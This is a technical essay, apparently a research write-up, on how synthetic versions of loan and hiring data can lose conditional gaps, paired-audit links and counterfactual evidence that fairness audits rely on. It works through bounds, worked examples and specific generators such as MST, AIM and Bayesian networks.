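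"In group s and approved" and "in group s" are both events, so a and a′ differ by at most TV, and so do p and p′. The rate a′/p′ is at most 1. The error in the group's rate is therefore at most 2·TV/p, and adding the two groups gives

error in the parity gap ≤ 2 · TV · (1/P(S=1) + 1/P(S=0))

For the counts above, the bound is 2 × 0.03 × (1/0.6 + 1/0.4) = 0.25. The actual error is only about 0.06, because the synthetic gap is 34/60 − 13/40 ≈ 0.24 instead of 0.3.

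Part of the slack comes from the factor of 2, which a more careful argument removes. Surplus approved women are also surplus women, so the two terms of the error partly cancel. Let b and b′ be the shares of the two tables that are in the group and refused, and let q = a′/p′. The error then becomes

[(1 − q)(a − a′) − q(b − b′)] / p

The weights 1 − q and q sum to 1 and each difference is at most TV, so the expression is at most TV/p. This lowers the bound for the loan table to 0.125.

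Both versions of the bound loosen quickly as a group gets smaller. With TV at 0.01, the original bound is 0.08 if women are 40% of applicants, 0.42 if they are 5% and 2.02 if they are 1%. The last figure is useless, since no gap can move by more than 2. A small error overall can be a large one for a small group, because 1% of the table is equal to a fifth of a group that makes up 5% of it. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), a paper on auditing group fairness when the data shift, has a similar constant in its proofs, which grows with the larger of 1/p₀ and 1/p₁.

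Generators also tend to make larger errors for small groups. Andrey and colleagues used American census survey data with about ten times as many white people as black people. They measured TV within each group and averaged it over all pairs of attributes. For one generator, AIM, under a strict privacy setting, the average was about 0.03 for white men and women and 0.09 for black men and women. Privacy noise was not the main cause of the gap, since a version of AIM without noise averaged about 0.03 for the white groups and 0.11 to 0.12 for the black groups.

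### What the other measures need

The same reasoning shows which part of the distribution each of the other measures depends on.

| Measure | What the synthetic table must reproduce |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap and disparate impact ratio in recorded decisions | 2-way marginal of S and Y |
| Generalized entropy, with approval as the benefit | 2-way marginal of S and Y |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity gaps in recorded decisions | 3-way marginal of S, Y and repayment R |
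| Consistency | Joint distribution of Y and every attribute in the distance |
| Situation testing | Joint distribution of S, Y and every attribute in the distance |
| Conditional gap | Joint distribution of S, Y and every attribute that people must share |
| Group gap or flip test for an existing model | Joint distribution of S and all the model's inputs |

Generalized entropy is an exception because, when the benefit is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, group sizes and approval rates determine both its between-group and within-group parts. A synthetic table with the right numbers of approvals and refusals in each of the two groups therefore preserves even the within-group part, which does not compare similar people.

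For the conditional gap among people with attributes x, the bound is the same except that P(X=x, S=s) replaces P(S=s), and TV is the distance between the joint distributions. Men with attributes x and women with attributes x may each make up 0.1% of the table. Even with a TV of 0.001, which would be very good for a wide table, the bound for their conditional gap is then 2 × 0.001 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 4, which is too large to be informative.

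Some data holders will release only low-order marginals. *A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation* (2022) works through such cases with a teaching file from the ONS. In one, the holder considers only pairwise marginals safe to release. In another, the generator gets the 3-way marginal of the demographic attributes and the 2-way marginal of each attribute with the target. These marginals were chosen because they are sufficient for one intended analysis, but they don't determine the conditional gaps.

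### Two tables with the same pairs of columns

A small example shows how much two tables with the same 2-way marginals can differ. A lender has two branches, A and B, and 100 men and 100 women apply at each. X is the branch (0 for A, 1 for B) and S is sex (1 for men, 0 for women). X and S are therefore independent and uniform. The synthetic table is the maximum-entropy table with the same 2-way marginals as the real one, so it spreads people over the combinations of values as evenly as those marginals allow.

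| Branch | Sex | Applicants | Approval rate, real | Approval rate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (X = 0) | Men | 100 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A (X = 0) | Women | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B (X = 1) | Men | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B (X = 1) | Women | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Every pair of columns has the same joint distribution in the real and synthetic tables. Both tables have 100 people for each combination of branch and sex. Men's approval rate is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 in the real table and (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 in the synthetic one. Women's is 0.4 in both, so the parity gap is 0.20 in both. Branch A approves 60% of its applicants in both tables, and branch B approves 40%.

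The conditional gaps are very different:

| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 | 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 |
| Branch B | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 |

In the synthetic data, the discrimination against women at branch A shrinks by two thirds. At branch B, a gap in favour of women becomes a gap of the same size in favour of men. An auditor with only the synthetic table would conclude that both branches have the same moderate bias, and would miss that branch A approves men at three times the rate of women. Chance cannot explain these changes. The conditional gap at either branch would differ by less than 0.19 between two random samples of this size about 95% of the time, but the synthetic gaps differ from the real ones by 0.4.

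Hernández, Zanette and Samengo (2015), in *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables*, show why the error has this form. A table of three yes-or-no columns has eight cells. If the 2-way marginals are fixed, the only possible change is to add an amount δ to four cells and subtract it from the other four, in a fixed pattern. In the maximum-entropy table, the odds ratio between men and women is the same at both branches. Here that ratio is (0.7/0.3)/(0.5/0.5) = 7/3 at branch A and (0.5/0.5)/(0.3/0.7) = 7/3 at branch B, compared with 21 and 3/7 in the real table. δ is 0.05, so each cell differs from the real table by 20 applicants out of a total of 400.

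All the tables that share these marginals can be written with a single number t. In the order of the table, their approval rates are

0.7 + t, 0.5 − t, 0.5 − t, 0.3 + t

where t can be anything from −0.3 to 0.3. The real table has t = 0.2 and the synthetic one has t = 0. The conditional gap is 0.2 + 2t at branch A and 0.2 − 2t at branch B, so each could be anywhere between −0.4 and +0.8. The marginals fix the average of the two gaps at 0.2 but not how it divides between the branches.

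This is a severe example. Hernández and colleagues measure a three-way interaction by how much the maximum possible entropy falls when the 3-way marginal is fixed as well as the 2-way ones. *Network information and connected correlations* calls this quantity the connected information of order three. For the two branches it is 0.13 bits, or 69% of all the statistical dependence in the table. In the written texts that Hernández and colleagues analysed, three-way interactions made up on average only 11% and 13% of the dependence among three words.

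Personal data can also contain three-way interactions, which pairs of columns don't capture. *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* (2022) reports tests of tables generated from all the 2-way marginals of two real data sources. The tests use a misfit score that is about 1 when the generating model is right. Scores for pairs of columns were close to 1, as they should be, but average scores for triples ranged from about 1.5 to more than 20. One source had very little evidence of three-way interactions. In the other, the strongest evidence was for age and sex together with marital status or with living in group quarters, such as a dormitory or nursing home, so the patterns that pairs missed included some involving sex.

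### The XOR case

The extreme case is Y = S XOR X, where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Branch A then approves every man and no women, and branch B approves every woman and no men, so the conditional gaps are +1 and −1, the largest possible.

No pair of columns reveals this. Half of the men and half of the women are approved, and so are half of the applicants at each branch. Each pair of S, X and Y is independent and each column is evenly split, so the maximum-entropy table with these pairwise marginals gives everyone an approval rate of 0.5. The parity gap is 0 in both tables, but both conditional gaps fall from their maximum to 0. The three-way interaction in the original table is 1 bit, the most that three binary columns can have.

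Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, used a larger version as a stress test. They drew independent features from a distribution centred on zero and set the label according to whether the number of positive features was odd or even. They generated differentially private synthetic tables and trained a classifier on each. With five features, classifiers trained on tables from any of the marginal-based generators did no better than guessing. A classifier trained on a table from a generator that matches whole records instead of marginals reached an AUC of 0.8.

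The marginal-based generators failed even though Tran and colleagues let them use marginals covering all the features and the label. Such marginals can be too noisy to use, because the number of counts doubles with each extra yes-or-no attribute and each count needs its own noise to protect privacy.

It is less clear how often real data resemble the XOR case. Tran and colleagues trained decision-tree models of different depths on Adult and other standard datasets. Deeper trees can use interactions among more attributes, but depth typically changed performance by less than 1%. They conclude that the benchmarks mostly contain low-order patterns and have made marginal-based generators look better than they are.

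That result is only weak evidence that conditional gaps are preserved in such data, because it concerns overall predictive performance. Suppose a branch handling 1% of a bank's applicants refuses all the women, who are half of the branch's applicants. A model that misses this completely would get at most 0.5% of the bank's applicants wrong as a result, so its overall accuracy would barely fall.

### Why conditional rates are harder to estimate

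A generator can reproduce only what it can estimate from the real records. The error in an average over n people typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of how many other columns the table has.

Conditional rates are estimated less precisely than group-wide rates because each uses far fewer records. In a dataset of 10,000 applicants, half of them women, with ten yes-or-no attributes and an overall approval rate of about 0.5, the standard error of the parity gap is 0.01. The ten attributes have 1,024 combinations, so if applicants are evenly spread, each combination contains about five men and five women, and the standard error of a conditional gap is about 0.3. With 20 attributes there are more than a million combinations, most of them empty.

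An estimator can do better by borrowing information from similar people, provided that approval rates change smoothly as the attributes change. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how much this can help. As Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, restates the result, the best possible rate for the expected squared error is

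n^(−2p/(2p + d))

where d is the number of attributes and p is the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. This is a minimax rate, meaning that no method can improve on it for every function of that smoothness.

With p = 1, halving the typical error takes 8 times as many records for one attribute, 128 times as many for five and 4,096 times as many for ten, a growth that statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. With p = 2, ten attributes still require 128 times as many.

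The conditional gap is the difference between two such functions. Liu and Neykov (2026), in *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation*, study the same quantity in a setting where S is a medical treatment and the gap is its effect on patients with features x. They prove that the best rate for the squared error, averaged over x, is again Stone's rate, n^(−2γ/(2γ + d)), where γ is the smoothness of the gap itself. The rate is slower unless the approval rates and the mix of men and women also vary smoothly enough with x. The error at the worst x shrinks more slowly than the average error, by a logarithmic factor.

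If a lender lowers every woman's chance of approval by the same 20 percentage points, the gap is constant and γ can be as large as we like. The rate then approaches 1/n, the same as for an average, so uniform discrimination is comparatively easy to estimate with enough smoothness elsewhere. Discrimination that changes sharply from one kind of applicant to the next has a low γ and is much harder to detect.

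These limits apply to both the real and the synthetic table, and the only way around them is to make assumptions about structure, since generating more rows does not help. Kohler lists several assumptions that lead to faster rates, such as that each attribute contributes separately to the outcome, or that attributes interact only in small groups, in which case the rate depends on the size of those groups instead of d. A generator that relies on such an assumption is more accurate if the assumption is true, but otherwise it smooths away the exceptions. The two branches above, for example, are an exception to the assumption that sex has the same effect on the odds of approval everywhere.

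A generator can also do worse than these rates. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere et al., 2023) simulated patient records with five columns, generated synthetic copies and repeated this 200 times at each of several sample sizes. With CTGAN, a generator based on neural networks, the average age in the copies was within 1% of the truth. But the effect of age on death, adjusted for disease stage and therapy, was 96% too small with 50 patients and 98% too small with 5,000, so extra data did not help. With Synthpop, which fits a regression for each column in turn and was given the dependencies between columns, the error fell from 19% to 2%.

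CTGAN does not always lose such effects. In the same paper's case study on Adult, an untuned version overestimated the effect of age on income by 4% on average. But the estimates from individual copies varied widely, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 59% of the time. Decruyenaere and colleagues suggest that tuning might have caused the failure on the patient data, because the tuning score compared the real and synthetic tables one column at a time.

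### When the copy is exact

Synthetic data can preserve conditional gaps. If the synthetic distribution is identical to the real one, every measure in the table above has the same population value in both. For the two branches, a generator that used the 3-way marginal of X, S and Y would have to estimate only eight counts, and would return conditional gaps close to +0.6 and −0.2.

Andrey and colleagues make the same point about the accuracy of synthetic data for different groups, and trace any loss of accuracy to two sources. Approximation errors occur when the generator cannot represent the real distribution, for example because it uses only pairs of columns. Estimation errors occur because the generator has a limited number of records or adds noise for privacy. Both errors can be small. In their experiments, the PrivBayes generator produced near-perfect copies with six yes-or-no attributes,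 40,000 records and a loose privacy setting.

A low total variation distance (TV) is harder to guarantee for wide tables, especially under differential privacy. *Statistical Theory of Differentially Private Marginal-based Data Synthesis Algorithms* (2023) proves a lower bound on the TV between the synthetic and real distributions when there are far fewer records than possible combinations of values. The bound applies to every differentially private generator, and its conditions hold for the Adult dataset. However, it is a worst-case bound, which means that each generator must copy some dataset badly, but not necessarily the one an auditor has.

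Even without privacy noise, modelling more detail does not always bring synthetic data closer to the population. *Categorical Distributions of Maximum Entropy under Marginal Constraints* (2022) fitted maximum-entropy models to samples of different sizes from the NHAMCS dataset, treating the full dataset as the population. On small samples, models that used only 2-way marginals were closer to the population on average than more complex models. On larger samples, 2-way marginals were consistently insufficient, and a good description seemed to need at least 3-way marginals. A modeller with few records may therefore have good reason to leave out interactions that an auditor wants to examine.

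### The group gap of an existing model

The parity gap is easy to preserve only when the decisions are a column in the table. For an existing model f that approves (1) or refuses (0) an applicant with attributes x, it depends on how S relates to all the attributes the model uses:

Σₓ f(x) × [P(X = x | S = 1) − P(X = x | S = 0)]

Y does not appear in this formula, so a synthetic table with the right counts of S and Y could show no gap for the bank in the earlier example, which approved by income band.

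Matching every pair of columns may not be enough either. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who have both a steady job and savings. Half of the men have both and half have neither, while half of the women have only a job and half have only savings. The model approves 50% of the men and none of the women, a gap of 0.5. But half of each sex has a job, half of each sex has savings, and half of the people with jobs have savings, so these three columns are another XOR case. If past decisions in the table depended only on sex, the maximum-entropy table with all the right 2-way marginals makes job and savings independent within each sex. The model would then approve 25% of the synthetic applicants of each sex, and the gap would disappear.

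A synthetic dataset has to reproduce less when the model is simpler. If a model scores each applicant by adding up separate points for each attribute, the gap in average scores between groups depends only on the 2-way marginals of S with each attribute. If the bank then approves everyone above a cut-off, the gap in approval rates depends on more than these marginals, because whether an applicant passes depends on how their points combine.

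TV provides a general bound here too. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* notes that if people in each cell have the same average outcome in two populations, a difference in composition can change the overall average of a 0-to-1 outcome by at most TV. An existing model meets this condition when the cells include all its inputs, because it gives identical records the same output. The error in its parity gap is therefore at most the TV between the real and synthetic distributions of men's attributes, plus the corresponding TV for women. In a wide table these distances can be close to 1, since few synthetic rows exactly match a real one, and the bound is then nearly uninformative. The actual error may still be small, because TV is the largest difference in probability across all events, while the parity gap depends only on the probability that the model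 approves someone.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) studies how much a fixed model's parity gap can change when the mix of applicants shifts. The gap is potentially most sensitive when the model approves about half of a group, and less sensitive when it approves almost everyone or almost no one.

The error can be large. When Yuan and Wang ran a random forest on Adult, its parity gap was 0.19 on the real records but 0.01 on synthetic copies. Their generator used only the pairs of columns needed to link all the attributes in a tree. They report that the copies were more accurate when the generator also had to include the pair S and Y. This is consistent with the formula, because linking S to Y also links S indirectly to the attributes that predict Y. The model's gap can then move closer to the real one, but only to the extent that those indirect links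 capture how men's and women's attributes differ in the real records.

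## Individual-level facts that even an exact copy of the distribution leaves out

A generator that copied the distribution of rows exactly would preserve conditional gaps and consistency. It would still leave out whom a row describes, which rows belong together, and what decision a person would have got if their sex had been different, because the distribution does not contain these facts.

### The person behind the record

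If a woman complains that a bank refused her a loan because of her sex, an investigator needs her application, the bank's decision and the applications of similar men. A fully synthetic table contains none of these. The generator produces every value in it, so any row that matches her application is a coincidence. The decision in that row is a random draw from the decisions for applicants like her. If the bank approves 70% of them, about 70% of the matching synthetic rows will show an approval, regardless of the decision she received.

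Kline and Walters (2020) point out in *Reasonable Doubt* that courts usually ask whether a particular plaintiff experienced discrimination, while a regulator may ask whether an employer systematically treats groups differently. With an exact synthetic copy of one employer's records, a regulator could answer its question, but a court could not.

It could still help to interpret a complaint. Kline and Walters study correspondence experiments, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real job advertisements. They combine direct evidence, which is how one employer treated its applicants, with indirect evidence about how employers in general behave. An earlier version of their paper, *Audits as Evidence* (2019), gives an example from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of names on résumés. An employer received two applications with white-sounding names and two with African-American-sounding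 names, and called back only the first two. If it ignored the names, the chance that its two callbacks would both go to white-sounding names was 1/6. Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of the employers who made two callbacks ignored the names, and that 34% of them called exactly the two white-sounding names. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this employer ignored the names is at most

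(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 ≈ 0.27

The 56% and the 34% describe a population, so a synthetic table with one row per employer could supply them. But the facts about this employer would have to come from outside the table.

Partially synthetic data keep a row for each real person and replace only some of the values, usually the most sensitive or identifying ones. Whether an investigator can check a complaint then depends on which columns the data holder replaced. Suppose a woman complains that a bank refused her but approved men with similar incomes. If the decisions are real but the incomes are artificial, the investigator can see that the bank refused her, but not whether it approved men with similar incomes. If the decisions are artificial, the table is no more useful for checking her complaint than a fully synthetic one. The investigator must also be able to find her row, and the real values that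 make this possible could help an intruder find it too.

### Records that belong together

Suppose researchers send 1,000 employers two equivalent applications each, one with a man's name (A) and one with a woman's name (B). The middle column of this table gives the results:

| Employer called | Real pairs | Rows paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 30 |
| Only A | 90 | 160 |
| Only B | 60 | 130 |
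| Neither | 750 | 680 |

The callback rate was 19% for A and 16% for B, a gap of 3 percentage points. In 15% of the pairs, the employer called back only one applicant.

Now suppose the data file has one row per application, with columns for sex and callback. A generator that draws rows one at a time can reproduce both rates and the 3-point gap, but its rows don't come in pairs. If an analyst matches the A rows with B rows at random, the expected share of discordant pairs is

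0.19 × 0.84 + 0.81 × 0.16 = 0.29

If every employer followed a fixed rule, the real pairs would show that 15% of employers treat the two names differently, while the random pairs would suggest 29%, almost twice the real figure.

Losing the pairs also makes the gap harder to establish. Employers who called one applicant often called the other too, so comparing the two within each employer removes much of the noise. The 95% interval for the gap is about 0.6 to 5.4 points with the pairs, but without them it widens to about −0.3 to 6.3 points and includes zero.

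The simplest solution is to give each employer one row, with one callback column for A and another for B. The pairing is then a 2-way marginal, which many generators reproduce well. This layout is awkward when the number of applications varies. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) analyses an experiment that aimed to send four pairs of applications, each with one Black and one white applicant, to 125 vacancies at each company. The experiment sent about 84,000 applications, but some vacancies closed before all eight were sent.

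Researchers send several applications per group to each job because they cannot tell discrimination from chance with only one. An employer who calls back every applicant with probability 0.5, regardless of name, will call back exactly one of a pair of applicants half the time. Kline and Walters treat each callback as a random draw, with a probability that depends on the job and the applicant's group. They prove that two applications per group at each job are enough to estimate how much the gap between these probabilities varies from job to job.

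The callback gap between groups can vary widely from job to job. In the three experiments Kline and Walters analyze in *Audits as Evidence*, the standard deviation of the gap averaged roughly twice its mean. Most jobs barely discriminated, and a few discriminated heavily. Kline and Walters estimate that at least 17% of all jobs in one of the experiments, by Nunley and colleagues, discriminated by race. Among jobs that called both white applicants and neither Black applicant, the figure was at least 85%.

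If a synthetic file reproduced the distribution of rows but lost the job labels, an analyst who grouped the rows at random into made-up employers would estimate the variation in bias between employers at about zero, because every group would be a sample from the same pool. All the employers would appear to have the same small bias, so a regulator would have no reason to investigate one before another, although the real data would have identified a few to investigate first.

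### Generators for linked tables

Some generators produce several linked tables, such as a table of vacancies (the parents) and a table of applications (the children), where each application includes the number identifying its vacancy. *Finding Connections* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the generator synthesises the parents first, then draws children for each one while controlling the number of children per parent.

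*ClavaDDPM* (Pang, Shafieinejad et al., 2024) aims to preserve correlations between children of the same parent. For example, if one of two loans on an account is in debt, the other probably is too. The generator gives each parent a cluster label, draws the number of children from the cluster's distribution, and then independently draws each child from that cluster. Children of the same parent therefore resemble each other only because they share a cluster.

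Two clusters of employers are enough, in principle, to preserve the callbacks in the paired audit. One cluster, with 69.6% of employers, would call nobody, and the other would call A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.526. These numbers reproduce all four real counts, even though callbacks are independent within each cluster. With only one cluster, the discordant share would return to 29%.

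If sex is a column in the applications table, however, the synthetic data would lose the matched design, in which every real employer got one application from a man and one from a woman. The generator draws each application's sex independently too. If a share q of a cluster's applications are from men, an employer with two applications gets one of each with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. We would therefore expect at least half of the synthetic employers to get two applications from men or two from women.

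Standard evaluations could miss such failures. Pang and colleagues assess correlations between children of the same parent by comparing the numbers of children per parent in the real and synthetic data. Random pairing would score perfectly on this test because every employer would still have two applications. One of their baselines works similarly. It generates each table separately, then assigns children to parents using only the real group sizes. On their California dataset, this baseline scored 99.89 out of 100, while the full generator scored 99.19 with the same underlying model.

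*Beyond Marginals* (Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi, 2026) uses a wider set of checks: whether every child has a valid parent, whether group sizes match, whether averages of the children's values have the right correlations, and whether children's values depend correctly on their parents'. None of these directly measures how often two children of the same parent agree. The three generators tested in the paper scored between 73.5% and 97.6% on the cross-table checks, and the paper calls preserving cross-table correlations an open challenge.

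A benchmark used in *Graph-Conditional Flow Matching for Relational Data Generation* (2025) is more promising. It adds summaries of the children to each parent's row, then trains a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones. In the paired audit, one such summary would be the average callback per employer. Random pairing would raise the share of employers with an average of 0.5 from 15% to 29%. But even the best possible classifier using only this average would be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and an evaluator could easily mistake that for a good result.

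*RelDiff* (2025) compares a newer, graph-based generator with six others on eleven databases. The databases named in the paper cover subjects such as shop sales and Formula 1 racing, and none is a paired discrimination audit. Generators for linked tables might preserve the pairing in such an audit, but none of these evaluations shows that they do.

### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual fairness concerns the decision a person would have received if they had been the other sex. Suppose two lenders each have applicants who are half men (S = 1) and half women (S = 0). U, a fair coin flip independent of S, stands for everything else that affects a decision. The first lender's decision is Y = U, and the second's is Y = U XOR S.

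| Sex | Recorded decision | Share of applicants | Decision with the other sex, Y = U | Decision with the other sex, Y = U XOR S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Approved | 1/4 | Approved | Refused |
| Man | Refused | 1/4 | Refused | Approved |
| Woman | Approved | 1/4 | Approved | Refused |
| Woman | Refused | 1/4 | Refused | Approved |

The first three columns are the same for both lenders, and both have a parity gap of zero. But changing an applicant's sex would never change the decision at the first lender and would always change it at the second. Even randomly assigning a sex to each application would not distinguish the lenders, because each would still approve half of the men and half of the women.

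*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent example about a patient who took a drug and died. Under one mechanism the patient would have died anyway, and under the other the patient would have survived without the drug. Both mechanisms produce the same observational data and the same randomised trial results.

The causal hierarchy has three layers of questions: associations in observed data, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals. The causal hierarchy theorem states that information from a lower layer almost never settles all the questions in a higher one. "Almost never" means that a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions are still possible. For example, if an experiment showed that a lender approves every man and refuses every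 woman, it would follow that changing anyone's sex changes the decision.

An analyst with the real table could not tell the two lenders apart either, so an exact copy loses nothing that the table held. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem, because assumptions about the mechanism can supply what the data lack. An analyst can add the same assumptions to the real table or to the copy, and generators built on causal graphs include them from the start.

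The defence is weaker when the real records are linked. Suppose two lenders each receive pairs of applications that differ only in sex, so that both applications in a pair have the same U. If the first lender always treats the two alike and the second always approves one and refuses the other, the share of discordant pairs is 0% for the first and 100% for the second. Synthesis row by row would drop the links, and pairing the rows at random would give about 50% for both lenders. The synthetic data would therefore lose evidence about counterfactual outcomes that the real data contained.

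That evidence depends on both applications sharing U. Kline and Walters assume instead that chance factors are independent across applications, even at the same job. Under their assumption, both lenders would have 50% discordant pairs in the real data too.

Sharing U is most plausible when software makes the decision. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs and made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and other details to signal one of four races and one of two sexes. All versions of an application had the same qualifications, so qualifications could not explain differences between their ratings. Eight language models, including GPT-4, generally gave moderately higher ratings to the women's versions than to the men's, and to the minority versions than to the white ones. A row-by-row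 copy of these ratings could keep the average differences, but it could not show how often changing the name and pronouns changed an applicant's rating.

### Estimating which decisions were biased

Sariola, Button and colleagues used audit data to estimate which individual decisions reflected age discrimination (*The Illusion of Fairness*, AAAI 2026). The data came from a field experiment by Neumark, Burn and Button, who sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings, about three per opening. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones, although their résumés were comparable.

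Sariola and colleagues first trained a random forest to predict callbacks from age group and the other attributes. They then made two predictions for each résumé, one as a younger applicant and one as an older applicant, and took the difference as the estimated effect of age. Finally, they removed callbacks from the younger applicants with the largest estimated effects and gave callbacks to older applicants who had none, until the two groups had equal rates. (The printed algorithm chooses the older applicants with the smallest effects. This looks like a slip, because those applicants are the least likely to have lost a callback because of their age.)

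A common remedy is to delete unsuccessful older applicants from the training data until the callback rates are equal, but its apparent result changed when the labels used for testing were corrected. Sariola and colleagues measured how much more often a model recommended younger applicants than older ones among people labelled "no callback". After the remedy, the difference for a random forest was −0.031 on the original labels, apparently favouring older applicants, but 0.042 on the corrected labels, favouring younger ones. Correcting the training labels as well reduced the difference to 0.017, though some of that improvement may come from using the same correction for training and testing. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent record of which applicants deserved a callback.

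The paper's "individual treatment effect" is a conditional gap, the expected difference between younger and older applicants with the same attributes, so it doesn't measure the effect on any one applicant. The random forest's ranking of individual records is also probably unreliable, because its AUC on the uncorrected data was 0.576, not much better than chance.

The method depends on the random assignment of age and does not use the links between résumés sent to the same opening. The extended version, *The Illusion of Fairness* (2025), lists the model's attributes, which include city, occupation and skills but no identifier for the employer or advertisement. An exact row-by-row copy would therefore support the same analysis.

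In the audit of 1,000 employers, changing only 15 labels in each group would equalise the callback rates, but 150 employers treated their two applicants differently. The real data identify those employers because they link the two applicants each one received, and a row-by-row copy loses those links.

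## How generators lose local differences in treatment

Each type of generator fits some dependencies between columns and uses a default for the rest, such as assuming that the columns are otherwise unrelated. A difference in treatment that affects only a few applicants is easy to lose this way.

A hypothetical bank has 100 branches, and 100 men and 100 women apply at each. Ninety-nine branches approve 60% of both men and women. The other, Northgate, approves 90% of men and 30% of women. The conditional gap is 0.6 at Northgate and 0 at every other branch, while the parity gap for the whole bank is only 0.006. The bank's table also has other columns, such as income and occupation.

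### Marginal-based generators

Marginal-based generators measure some tables of counts and produce rows that agree with them. One of the best known is MST, which comes from McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*. It has five steps:

1. Count the values in each column separately, and add random noise to the counts for privacy.
2. Score every pair of columns by how far its real counts are from the counts that independence would predict.
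3. Pick high-scoring pairs one at a time, with some randomness for privacy, skipping any pair whose columns are already connected. With d columns this gives d − 1 pairs, which form a spanning tree.
4. Count the combinations of values in each chosen pair, and add noise again.
5. Find the maximum-entropy distribution that best fits the noisy counts, and produce rows from it.

An earlier version of MST, NIST-MST, won a contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2018. It scored pairs of columns by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about the other, and it could calculate this from public data. MST has to use the private data, so it scores pairs by the difference in counts, which one person's record barely changes.

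No pair of columns contains the Northgate gap. Northgate approves 60% of its applicants, like every other branch, and has the same mix of men and women. At best, MST includes the pair of sex and decision. The synthetic table would then have the right parity gap, 0.006, but the gap at Northgate would also be 0.006.

MST might not even include that pair. In a table of 50 columns, the tree has 49 of the 1,225 pairs. An example in McKenna and colleagues' paper shows what can happen to a pair that is left out. They took 1,000 records from the 1940 US census and measured two pairs, sex with labour force status and labour force status with school attendance. They then estimated the table of all three columns. Treating school attendance as the outcome, we can calculate the gaps between men and women from their counts:

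| | Men in school | Women in school | Overall gap | Gap among people outside the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.01 | +0.34 |
| Same two pairs, no noise | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Same two pairs, with noise | 0.24 | 0.45 | −0.21 | 0 |

The conditional gap disappears because the model makes sex and schooling independent once labour force status is known. The overall gap changes too, by more than the roughly 0.07 we would expect between two random samples. McKenna and colleagues describe the estimated three-column table as pretty close to the true one, so a table can look acceptable overall and still have the wrong gaps.

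The remedy is to measure the marginal that captures the local difference. One of the contest's three scoring criteria covered income inequality and the gender wage gap in each city, so NIST-MST always measured the 3-way marginal of sex, city and income. With the privacy parameter ε at 1 (a smaller ε means more noise), its error score on this criterion was 0.04, compared with 0.22 for another finalist. A data holder can do the same for any conditional gap identified in advance.

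Some generators use a different last step. *SoK* (2026) describes one that starts from rows with unrelated columns and changes individual values until the rows match the noisy counts. If those counts cover only single columns and pairs of columns, nothing in this procedure would recreate the Northgate gap either.

AIM can choose larger marginals. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, start from a model in which all columns are independent and improve it in rounds. The user supplies a list of marginals that matter. In each round, AIM favours the marginals on that list, or smaller ones within them, with the highest score

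w × (current error − √(2/π) × σ × number of cells)

where w is the marginal's relevance to the user's list, the current error is the sum of the differences between the real counts and the model's, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The subtracted term is the error that the noise itself would cause. AIM measures the chosen marginal, refits the model and repeats. It also rules out marginals that would make the model too large to compute.

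The marginal of sex, branch and decision has 400 cells, so with σ = 10 the subtracted term is about 3,200. The Northgate gap adds only 120 to the current error, because four counts are off by 30 each. The score is therefore negative, and AIM would not prioritise this marginal unless σ fell below about 0.4, which is almost no noise. But if all 100 branches had gaps of that size, some favouring men and others women, the error would be 12,000 and the score would be clearly positive. AIM can preserve widespread differences in treatment that MST would miss, but it is likely to lose an isolated one.

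### Copulas, Bayesian networks and trees

A Gaussian copula converts each value into a position on a bell curve according to its rank in the column. It estimates the correlation between every pair of columns on this scale, draws new rows from a multivariate normal distribution with those correlations, and converts the results back into ordinary values. Because it has only one correlation for each pair of columns, it cannot represent a gap at one branch but not at the others. In the earlier example with two branches, it would give the same approval rates as the maximum-entropy table.

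There is little direct evidence on copulas. In *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, Zhang (2026) used one to try to repair a neural generator that had lost some of the dependence between columns, but the copula did not restore the lost dependence.

A Bayesian network puts the columns in an order, gives each column a few "parents" from earlier in the order, and stores a table of probabilities for the column given its parents. If sex and branch are both parents of the decision, the network stores an approval rate for each of the 200 combinations and keeps the Northgate gap, with a standard error of about 0.055. If only one of them is a parent, the gap is lost. The PrivBayes generator, for example, limits the number of combinations in each table in proportion to ε, so sex or branch may be left out because columns that predict decisions at every branch are likely to be chosen first.

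Sequential generators such as Synthpop fit a model for each column instead of using a table. Decruyenaere and colleagues used Synthpop's regression version. A regression with one coefficient for sex and one for each branch gives sex the same effect at every branch, so it would miss a different effect at Northgate unless the modeller added an interaction between sex and branch.

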